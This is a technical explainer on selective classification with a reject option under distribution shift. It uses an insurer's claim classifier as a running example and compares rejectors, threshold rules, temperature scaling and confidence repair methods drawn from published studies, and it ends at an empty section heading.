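# Learning to reject or adapt a pretrained classifier with a small calibration set under distribution shift

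## A trained classifier, unfamiliar inputs and a few hundred labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets the model decline some inputs, usually so that a person can handle them, and make fewer errors on the rest. The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who looked for the optimal design of a character-reading machine and put separate weights on misreading a character, rejecting it and reading it correctly. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) points out that most methods since then assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Often they do not, and the classifier's owner has to choose between rejecting more of its predictions, training it further and replacing it.

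Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claim letters into motor, home, travel and health. The model was trained on letters written by policyholders. The insurer then buys a competitor whose claims arrive as terse brokers' summaries full of abbreviations, and the model misclassifies these more often than the letters. Staff have time to label 500 summaries.

The existing model is the *base classifier*. The policyholders' letters come from its *source distribution*, and the brokers' summaries come from the *target distribution*. Any difference between the two distributions is a *distribution shift*. The 500 labelled summaries form a *calibration set*, a small labelled sample that the base classifier was not originally trained on.

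The staff can use the 500 labels to build a *rejector*, a function that decides whether to accept each prediction, without changing the base classifier. This requires only the classifier's outputs, such as its class probabilities, and a record of which predictions were wrong, so it works even when the model is available only through a vendor's interface. The simplest version, which Liang and colleagues describe, needs no training. The staff compute a confidence score for each calibration example, compare the scores with the errors and pick a cut-off. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) trains a separate selector network to decide which predictions to accept from a fixed black-box model.

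*Finetuning* means further training some or all of a pretrained model's weights, so it requires access to them. Training a new classifier requires only a generic pretrained model, such as a small language model, and doesn't use the base classifier's weights or outputs. However, it discards whatever the base classifier learned from the letters. The insurer can also combine these methods, for instance by finetuning on 350 summaries and keeping 150 to set a rejection threshold.

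Finetuning uses each label as the correct class out of four, while a rejector uses it only to learn whether the base classifier was right. If the base classifier gets 80% of the summaries right, the 500 labeled summaries include only about 100 errors to learn from. A rejector also cannot correct errors, so at best it sends the 20% that are misclassified to a clerk.

### Coverage and selective risk on ten predictions

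El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the standard definitions. Let f be the base classifier and g the rejector, with g(x) = 1 when it accepts the prediction f(x) and 0 when it rejects it. *Coverage* is the average of g(x), the share of inputs accepted. *Selective risk* is the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, it is the error rate among accepted predictions. Under shift, both averages are over the target distribution.

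The table shows ten invented predictions on brokers' summaries, sorted by the highest probability the base classifier assigns to any class. The usual baseline, *MaxProb*, uses this probability as the confidence score. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk from accepting that prediction and all those above it.

| Rank | MaxProb | Prediction | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
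| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.83 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.76 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.72 | right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.61 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.54 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40.0% |

A threshold of 0.80 accepts six predictions, one of them wrong, for a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 16.7%. Plotting the last column against the coverage column gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The curve need not rise smoothly. Here it jumps at the confident mistake in third place, then falls as correct predictions follow. The area under the curve, taken as the average of the ten risks, is 0.222, and smaller is better. A random order would give 0.40 on average, and ranking all four errors last would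 give 0.113.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends this area as the main measure because it reflects both how often the classifier errs and how well the score sorts its errors. A measure of sorting alone can favor a method that makes the classifier worse, since the added errors may be easy to spot. The two measures disagreed on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ConfidNet, a trained confidence estimator, had looked better on sorting alone than a softmax baseline that averages repeated runs with random units switched off. But the baseline also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better (lower) area, 0.067 against 0.073. The same problem arises when comparing a rejector with a finetuned model, because finetuning changes which errors the classifier makes.

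The area can change a lot with a single prediction when the sample is small. If the third prediction had been right, the area would have dropped from 0.222 to 0.079. Five hundred labels are much better than ten, but the estimates are still coarse. If a rejector accepts 250 of the 500 inputs and 5% of those are wrong, the estimate of selective risk is based on only twelve or thirteen errors and has a margin of nearly three percentage points either way. A *certificate* is a statement that selective risk is below a limit, and it must be true with a chosen probability over the calibration sample, so it has to allow for this uncertainty.

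### Chow's rule

Where to put the threshold depends on what a rejection costs. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c. If a misfiled claim costs the insurer £40 and a clerk's reading costs £12, then c = 0.3. Write e(x) for the probability that the base classifier's prediction on x is wrong. The expected costs are:

- accept: 1 × e(x) + 0 × (1 − e(x)) = e(x)
- reject: c

So it is better to reject when e(x) > c and to accept when e(x) < c, and a tie can go either way. The decision on one claim does not change the cost of another, so making the better choice for each claim also minimises the total cost. This is Chow's rule. For two classes, the rule is to answer "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 1 − c, "negative" when it is below c, and to reject in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out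 that with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. A rejector only has to learn which side of each threshold the probability falls on, which is easier than estimating the probability.

Many users cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. They prefer to fix a maximum selective risk and accept as much as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rejector has the same form in all three problems, with only the threshold differing. It accepts x if the expected loss at x is below the threshold and rejects x if it is above, choosing at random at exact ties where necessary. They also showed that this holds for any fixed classifier, however poor, so it applies to the insurer's classifier.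 A user who tolerates 5% errors on average can usually accept some predictions with an error probability above 5%, because safer predictions offset them.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on e(x), which nobody observes. The obvious substitute is 1 − MaxProb. With c = 0.3, the rule then accepts the first eight predictions in the table, and its two errors and two rejections give a total loss of 2 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. Accepting only the first six would have given 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The rule accepts too many predictions because the reported probabilities average 0.82, although only six predictions in ten are right.

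Moving the threshold does not always fix this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) describes two overlapping classes where the estimated probability is too high for one and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts predictions of the first class that it should reject and rejects predictions of the second that it should accept. No single value recovers the best reject region, but a separate threshold for each class does. In the paper's trial on satellite-style images of English farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at the rejection rates compared, up to 20%. However, the thresholds were fitted on the test data, where five adjustable thresholds will almost always do at least as well as one. With 100 errors spread over four classes, the insurer would have about 25 errors for setting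 each threshold.

### How different shifts change the error probability

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives the usual definition, which it credits to Shimodaira (2000), that P(X) differs between training and use while P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the features, stays the same. The brokers' summaries are an example, as long as a burst pipe belongs under "home" whoever describes it. A classifier with exact class probabilities for every possible text would need no correction here. A real classifier only approximates those probabilities, and fitting it to the source data does little to constrain its predictions on abbreviations it rarely saw. If the merged company instead moved burst pipes to another department, P(Y|X) itself would change. Only new labels or a new rulebook can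 reveal this second kind of change, called conditional shift.

*Label shift* is a change in how common the classes are, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays, trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still in use during a winter outbreak. Suppose the share has risen to 5%. The odds of pneumonia before seeing an X-ray are then about 53 times higher, and by Bayes' rule, so are the odds after seeing it. An X-ray that used to indicate a 10% chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 9) now indicates a chance of about 85%. The classifier still predicts "no pneumonia" for such X-rays with 90% confidence, and is now wrong about most of them.

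Pure label shift is also the easiest kind to correct. For each class i, the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to i equals the sum, over true classes j, of the rate at which it assigns inputs of class j to i, multiplied by the new frequency of j. The rates come from source data and the shares from unlabelled target inputs, so Lipton and colleagues solve the equations for the new frequencies without target labels. The method fails if the classifier cannot distinguish some classes, or if the target contains a class that the source lacked.

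Such *new classes* are the third case. If the competitor also sold pet insurance, the classifier gives every pet claim one of the four old labels, so e(x) = 1 whatever the reported probability. Terminology varies, and Liang and colleagues use "label shift" for new classes but not for changed frequencies.

The harm differs a good deal between these cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on choosing among listed options. Moving to a new domain with many possible user intents did the most harm. New classes lowered accuracy by only four to five points, because the models could answer "none of the above" and often did so correctly. The insurer's classifier does not have that option. Changed class frequencies did not lower accuracy, but the news dataset used for that test was easier than the average of the original tasks, so the result may make the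 models look more robust than they are. Even a change that left the task the same could lower accuracy. One near-duplicate wrong option reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 73.3% to 59.3%, and the larger model's only from 91.1% to 89.7%.

### Calibration, ordering and unfamiliarity

Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so that predictions given 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration is separate from ranking right predictions above wrong ones. If every prediction in the table had a score of 0.60, the scores would be perfectly calibrated on those ten predictions but useless for choosing among them. Halving every score would ruin calibration but leave the order, and therefore the risk-coverage curve, unchanged.

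*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier's ranking of its predictions with a perfect ranking, which puts every correct prediction ahead of every error. For a classifier with accuracy a, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to coverage a, and at higher coverage the accuracy among accepted predictions is a divided by coverage. In the table a = 0.6, so the best possible selective risk at 80% coverage is 25%, which MaxProb attains. At 60% coverage the best is zero, and MaxProb has 16.7%. A correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot close that gap, since it accepts the same predictions at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, can reorder predictions slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100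 it improved calibration for three image networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap most. The gap widened as the shift became more severe.

Calibration still matters to anyone who applies Chow's rule with a fixed c. A correction that lowered 0.83 to 0.72 and 0.76 to 0.65 would reduce the number of accepted predictions in the table from eight to six, lowering the loss by 0.4 without changing the curve. Calibration also matters when users need the probability itself. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably correct, but a doctor would want to know about the 30% risk.

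A rejector that predicts errors also differs from an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed absent from training is unfamiliar, but the classifier may still label it correctly, and it may mislabel an ordinary bear. Unfamiliarity guarantees an error only for something like a meerkat, which belongs to neither class. In their experiments on image classifiers from 2022 and before, the detectors did best on inputs far from the task, such as house numbers, and did worse than softmax baselines like MaxProb under covariate shift. Many detectors also don't measure unfamiliarity directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they test whether an input produces atypical internal features or an unconfident prediction, either of which can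 happen with familiar inputs and fail to happen with unfamiliar ones.

Better detection would not help the insurer. Every broker's summary comes from the target distribution, so a perfect detector would reject them all, including those the base classifier files correctly.

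## Checking how the classifier fails on the new inputs

Before choosing a remedy, the insurer should find out how the base classifier fails on brokers' summaries. A first batch of 100 or 200 labels is enough for a rough answer if staff draw the summaries at random. If they pick the ones that look hard, the batch will not represent the target distribution. Detecting a shift that begins after this batch requires monitoring the incoming summaries.

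### Three measurements on a first batch

Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 94% on held-out policyholders' letters to 80% on 100 summaries, where its MaxProb averages 0.91. Its probabilities on the summaries are then 11 points too high on average. This kind of overconfidence also occurs in question answering.

The AUROC measures how well MaxProb ranks right predictions above wrong ones. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong prediction, in which the right one has the higher MaxProb. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. In the earlier table of ten predictions, it is 19 out of 24, or 0.79. Suppose it is 0.75 for the batch. The table below gives approximate 95% intervals for all three measurements. The interval for the AUROC assumes that confidence scores follow bell curves.

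| Measurement | Estimate | Interval with 100 labels | Interval with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 71% to 87% | 74% to 85% |
| Average MaxProb minus accuracy | 11 points | 3 to 19 points | 5 to 17 points |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.83 |

With 100 labels, a fall in accuracy from 94% to 80% is clear, but a fall to 90% would not be, because the confidence interval would run from 83% to 94%. With 200 labels, the interval would run from 85% to 93%, which just excludes 94% and so shows a drop.

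The ranking is the hardest to judge, because the batch of 100 contains only 20 errors. That is too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.63, which would make MaxProb a poor basis for rejection, from one of 0.87, which would make it a good one. Looking at the ten least confident predictions doesn't resolve this either. A random ranking would put two errors among them on average, but four or more about 11% of the time.

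Many papers measure calibration by *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. This measure is unreliable on a small batch. With ten groups of ten predictions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an average difference of nearly ten points. The overall difference between average confidence and accuracy is less affected by chance, although overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

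| What the batch shows | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and ranking both hold up | Keep the classifier and set a threshold on MaxProb |
| Probabilities are too high, but the ranking holds up | Rescale the probabilities, or choose the threshold on target labels |
| The ranking is poor | Compute another score from the same outputs, or train a rejector |
| Accuracy is too low for the coverage needed | Finetune or replace the classifier |

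The last row follows from arithmetic. If accuracy is a and the highest tolerable selective risk is r, even a rejector that ranks the inputs perfectly can accept at most a/(1 − r) of them. With a 5% risk limit, that is 84% of the summaries at 80% accuracy and 42% at 40% accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration in 2017, divides the classifier's raw scores z, called *logits*, by a positive number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

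p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The usual choice of T minimises the average of −log(p) over a labelled sample, where p is the probability given to the true class. The method suits a small calibration set because T is the only number to fit.

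Whether it changes the ranking depends on the number of classes. For each class other than the predicted one, let d_j be the predicted class's logit minus the logit of class j. Then:

MaxProb = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T))

With two classes there is a single difference d, and MaxProb rises with d at every temperature. Changing the temperature therefore never changes how MaxProb orders the inputs.

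With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of inputs by MaxProb. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which the largest logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 1 for one input, and by 0.1 and 3 for another. At T = 1 their MaxProbs are 0.576 and 0.512, so a threshold would accept the first input before the second. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. The closest competing class matters most at low temperatures, and the sum of the differences matters most at high temperatures. If each input's differences are sorted by size and one input has the larger difference at every position, the two inputs keep their order at all temperatures. Otherwise they may swap.

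Rabanser and Papernot expect a change in temperature to swap few pairs of inputs in the MaxProb ranking, because the MaxProbs of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. But a pair stays swapped after the temperature passes such a point, so a large change can swap many pairs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis that includes the same work, gives the figures for their CIFAR-100 result. For a small convolutional network, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, but it reduced the area between the accuracy-coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking only from 0.086 to 0.085.

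### Why real classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap at each coverage level by the sum of five terms:

- **Label noise:** the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because the input does not fully determine the answer.
- **Approximation error:** how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
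- **Ranking error:** the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs, compared with accepting those most likely to be right.
- **Sampling error:** the uncertainty from measuring on n examples, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- **Training and shift:** the effects of imperfect optimisation and of a change in distribution.

Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of being right on every summary, and nothing in the text distinguishes the easy ones from the hard ones. A perfect ordering would have no errors up to 80% coverage, whereas any real score would have a 20% error rate. The ranking error is still zero, because no score based on the text could do better. Part of the gap may therefore be impossible for any rejector to close.

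The bound is more useful for listing the causes of the gap than for measuring how much each contributes. Label noise and approximation error add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The inequality would therefore hold without the ranking term, so the insurer cannot use it to work out how much of its gap comes from bad ranking. To separate the causes, Rabanser and Papernot varied them one at a time. Higher-capacity networks came closer to the perfect ordering on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. Selective accuracy was lower on images whose labels people disagreed about more.

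Rabanser tested shift on CIFAR-10C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over all coverage levels, the accepted predictions were less accurate than under a perfect ordering by 0.4 percentage points on clean images and 10.6 points at the strongest of five corruption levels. This gap also widened on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset of tissue images, when the test images came from a different hospital system.

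Some of this widening would occur even if the score sorted errors as well as before, because a less accurate classifier makes more errors for the score to misplace. For a random ordering at accuracy a, the area is −a ln a, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) divides the measured area by this random-order value, so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one.

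### Repairing a confidence score without retraining

Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some were accurate, but their confidence scores were very bad at separating correct predictions from errors. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had a selective risk of at least 5% at every threshold on MaxProb.

The repair changes the confidence score but not the predictions. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their p-norm, (Σ|z_j|^p)^(1/p), and uses the largest resulting number as the new confidence score. The user tries several values of p on labelled data, picks the one with the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve, and goes back to MaxProb if none improves on it. After the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% selective risk at 55.3% coverage.

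Temperature scaling also helped this network, but how much it helped depended on the objective used to choose T. On the normalised scale, MaxProb scored 0.44. A temperature fitted for calibration lowered this to 0.35, and one chosen to minimise the area under the risk-coverage curve lowered it to 0.20. The p-norm score reached 0.17. So temperature scaling can reorder predictions substantially, at least with 1,000 classes. For VGG16, an older network, MaxProb scored 0.184 and none of the methods noticeably improved on this. Overall, 58 of the 84 classifiers gained from the repair.

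The classifiers that needed repair were often underconfident, with too much probability spread over unlikely classes. Those with very high probabilities tended to rank their predictions well, so overconfidence was not the cause of the bad rankings. Cattelan and Silva suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. The insurer therefore cannot infer from the 11-point overconfidence that its classifier ranks predictions badly.

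The repair needs fewer than 500 labelled images for near-optimal results on ImageNet and fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. It also works through a vendor's interface that returns all the class probabilities, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which subtracting the average removes. It is useless with two classes, because the two centred logits are equal and opposite, so every input gets the same score after division. The insurer's four classes give the score more room to vary, but far less than ImageNet's 1,000.

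The gains also carried over to shifted images, although Cattelan and Silva chose p on clean ones. A ResNet-50 network had 80.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.9% at the second of five corruption levels. To regain 80.8% accuracy among accepted predictions, coverage had to fall to 52.3% with MaxProb and 58.6% with the p-norm score. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, the corresponding coverages were 76.2% and 78.7%. Cattelan and Silva, in *On selective classification under distribution shift*, attribute the remaining deterioration to the fall in accuracy, since less accurate classifiers also tend to rank their predictions somewhat worse.

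### Severe shift and corrections fitted on source data

Rejecting low-confidence predictions can lose most of its benefit under stronger shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, August 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its outputs for four sets of satellite and aerial images, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the fifth. The accuracy gained by dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and became slightly negative for one encoder under cloud and three under sensor noise.

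Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention fails because the models are confidently wrong, but falling accuracy also explains part of the result. When at least 10% of predictions are wrong, dropping 10% of all predictions can raise accuracy by at most a ninth of its original value. The largest possible gain is therefore 9.3 percentage points on the clean images, 3.8 at the third cloud level and 1.7 at the fifth.

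The area of the gap is more informative. It averaged 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at the third cloud level and 0.201 at the fifth. Dividing each area by the value a random ranking would give at that average accuracy yields roughly 0.26, 0.51 and 0.71. The ranking got much worse under cloud but was still better than chance on average. At 15% accuracy, even a perfect ranking would mean rejecting most images, so the classifier itself needs to change.

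Lehmann and colleagues also fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images. At the third cloud level, it barely changed the expected calibration error of the satellite-pretrained encoders, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. Averaging five linear classifiers helped somewhat at that level. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. They fitted all these corrections without shifted data. The insurer's 100 labelled summaries are more useful for choosing T than thousands of policyholders' letters, because T has to correct the overconfidence on summaries.

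*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) looks for the best correction when users have no target labels. It tests calibration methods on eight image tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. The methods that held up best were calibrated on ordinary calibration images plus a few images unrelated to the task, which were photographs of textures. About one texture image for every ten ordinary images worked well for most methods and datasets. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a newer method designed for shift.

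The textures often made calibration on source data worse. They also tended to hurt when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged several models. Calibrating each model on ordinary source data before averaging worked better. The study measured the accuracy of the probabilities, so it does not establish that the textures improve the ranking.

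## Training a rejector on the classifier's outputs

Temperature scaling and the p-norm score each have only one number to fit. With a few hundred labels, the insurer can instead fit a small model that combines several signs of an error. The base classifier stays frozen, and the work takes four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 350 of the 500 labelled summaries and record its class probabilities.
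2. Mark each prediction 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
3. Describe each summary by a short list of numbers, its features, such as the four class probabilities in descending order, the predicted class and the number of words.
4. Fit a binary classifier that predicts the mark from the features.

The fitted model is the rejector. Its estimated probability that a prediction is right replaces MaxProb as the confidence score, and the other 150 summaries are used to set the threshold. Common choices for the model are logistic regression, which adds up the features with fitted weights, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each fitted on a random resample of the data. The base classifier must not have been trained on any of the summaries, because it makes unusually few errors on its training examples.

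A logistic regression with MaxProb as its only feature would normally leave the order of the inputs unchanged, so any better ranking has to come from other features. The predicted class can help. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) used the 2018 language model BERT to judge whether one sentence from a dialogue follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT was right 94% of the time when it predicted "follows", 91% when it predicted "contradicts" and 76% when it predicted "neither". A random forest that used the predicted label, the probabilities and the sentence lengths cut the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.074 to 0.039 on new examples from the same dataset.

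### Question answering with a third dataset

The best-known test of the recipe under shift also used BERT. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of the passage. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. Neither BERT nor the rejector had been trained on that dataset.

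The rejector was a random forest trained on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a third dataset, which represented unfamiliar questions that a developer might foresee. Another 400 questions from each dataset were used to choose its settings. Its seven features were the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the predicted answer. The results below are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the third dataset and the test dataset.

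| Confidence score | Area under the curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.205 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with BERT also trained on the third dataset | 0.196 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Rejector trained on SQuAD only | 0.193 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Rejector trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 0.185 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible order for the SQuAD-trained BERT | 0.096 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

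The last row follows from the earlier formula, because BERT answered about 60% of the mixture correctly, and 0.6 / 0.8 is 75%. At 80% accuracy, the best rejector closed 29% of the gap between MaxProb and this limit. Most of that gain came from training on SQuAD alone, which added 5.4 points of coverage. The third dataset added another 2.4.

The 2,000 outside questions were more useful for training the rejector than for training BERT, although the reverse was true when they came from the test dataset itself. Averaging BERT's probabilities over 30 runs with random units switched off, without any rejector, gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly better than the rejector in the table. A rejector that used these averages as features reached 60.0%. But the averaging takes 30 times the computation and requires access to the model's internals.

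### Why one threshold fails on a mixture

BERT's MaxProb was lower on questions from outside SQuAD, but it didn't fall enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. Among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD questions and about 45% on other questions. With a rejection cost of 0.3, Chow's rule would accept the SQuAD answers, whose error probability was about 0.20, and reject the others, whose error probability was about 0.55. A threshold on MaxProb can't separate the two groups because their MaxProb is the same.

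Part of the mismatch came from the scoring. SQuAD's test questions have several accepted answers but its training questions have only one, which made BERT underconfident on SQuAD. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per test question, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD but still too high on other datasets.

At 80% accuracy, 68% of the questions that the rejector accepted came from SQuAD, compared with 62% for MaxProb. Together with the coverage figures, these shares imply that the rejector accepted about 76% of the SQuAD questions and 36% of the unfamiliar ones, while MaxProb accepted about 59% and 37%. The rejector's extra coverage therefore came from questions like those BERT was trained on. When the test questions came only from SQuAD, or only from an unfamiliar dataset, the rejector had almost no advantage over MaxProb.

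Varshney and colleagues obtained similarly small gains when they tested random forests on unfamiliar datasets without mixing in source data. They trained BERT separately on six source datasets, and trained each forest only on source data. The forests reduced the average area on unfamiliar datasets in all six cases, by 0.006 to 0.023. On adversarial datasets, whose examples are designed to mislead models, the forests did worse than MaxProb in five of the six cases.

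A rejector of this kind should help the insurer most if letters and summaries share a queue and a threshold. But the insurer knows which documents come from brokers, so it could get much of the same benefit by setting a separate MaxProb threshold for each group. Within the summaries, the rejector can improve on MaxProb only by using signs of error that MaxProb doesn't capture, and these experiments give little reason to expect a large gain there.

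Kamath and colleagues also tried using an out-of-distribution detector for the confidence score. They trained the same random forest on the same features to distinguish SQuAD questions from others, and coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 37.9%, well below MaxProb's coverage.

### Which features and datasets helped

Kamath and colleagues removed features from the rejector and measured the coverage again.

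| Features removed | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| Highest probability | 55.5% |
| Second to fifth probabilities | 54.3% |
| All five probabilities | 24.6% |
| Passage length | 51.7% |
| Length of the predicted answer | 55.7% |

Removing the highest probability makes little difference if the next four remain, but a rejector without any probabilities is far worse than MaxProb. Passage length helps because a longer passage contains more possible wrong answers, and because typical lengths differ between datasets, so the length is partial evidence of which dataset a question came from. Adding the length of the question, or its word overlap with the passage, did not help. Kamath and colleagues suspect that such features mean different things in different datasets. A long SQuAD question may be easier to match to the passage, while a long question in HotpotQA, whose questions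 require combining several facts, may contain a conjunction that BERT cannot handle.

The rejector beat MaxProb for every pair of outside datasets, and by a wider margin when the two datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other most. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA. The insurer might therefore get some use from labelled summaries written by another broker, but less from labelled phone transcripts.

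Kamath and colleagues read 100 answers marked wrong that a rejector trained with NewsQA had confidently accepted on TriviaQA. In 62 of them, BERT had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different stretch of text that should have counted as correct. Among 100 correct answers that the rejector had confidently rejected, 45 required linking a pronoun or other reference to something far away in the passage, which SQuAD and NewsQA rarely require. On HotpotQA, 65 of 100 such rejected answers were the only plausible candidate in the passage, so BERT may have guessed them. With only about 70 errors to learn from, a few mislabelled cases matter, so the insurer should have a second person check every prediction marked wrong.

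### Adding the content of the input

Probabilities and lengths hold little information about a question's content, so Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, added an embedding to these features. The embedding is a list of 768 numbers, made by averaging the question-answering model's final-layer values over the words of the question and passage. Zhang et al. also translated the passage into French or German and back, and added the embedding of the resulting paraphrase.

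They trained one rejector on SQuAD and Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and tested it on four other datasets. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 45.9% for MaxProb and 51.5% with the features from Kamath and colleagues, including those from repeated runs. Adding the embedding raised coverage to 56.5%, and adding the paraphrase as well raised it to 57.6%. When HotpotQA replaced Natural Questions in training, the four figures were 38.3%, 39.7%, 42.7% and 43.9%.

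The richer features helped much less when the rejector's training data lacked the kind of difficulty found in the test data. On SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence added at the end, they raised coverage from 25.4% to 37.3% when the rejector was trained on such passages, but only from 24.7% to 27.5% when it was trained on ordinary datasets.

Embeddings from a general-purpose BERT, which had no part in answering the questions, worked nearly as well as those from the question-answering model. On unfamiliar datasets, a rejector using only the BERT embeddings told right answers from wrong ones 62.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the question-answering model's embeddings and 56.8% for MaxProb. An insurer that can reach its classifier only through a vendor's interface could therefore still use embeddings from a separate model. But the rejectors in this study trained on thousands of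 examples. With 768 numbers per summary, a linear rule can almost always separate 350 summaries perfectly into right and wrong, even if they were marked at random.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use embeddings to produce a smaller set of features. They set aside part of the labelled data as a reference set and find the k reference questions most similar to each new question. The features are whether the language model answered each of these k questions correctly, how similar each is to the new question, and the mean and standard deviation of both, 2k + 4 numbers in total. The rejector combines them with existing uncertainty scores.

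This consistently improved on using the scores alone across the datasets and models they tried, but adding the full embeddings gave no consistent gain. The insurer would have to split its labels again, perhaps into 200 reference summaries and 150 for fitting the rejector. If the same summaries were used for both, each would be its own nearest neighbour, and its features would contain the mark the rejector is meant to predict. When the base classifier is a language model that explains its answers, the explanation can also supply features, as *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found for labels on classroom transcripts.

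### Too few errors to learn from

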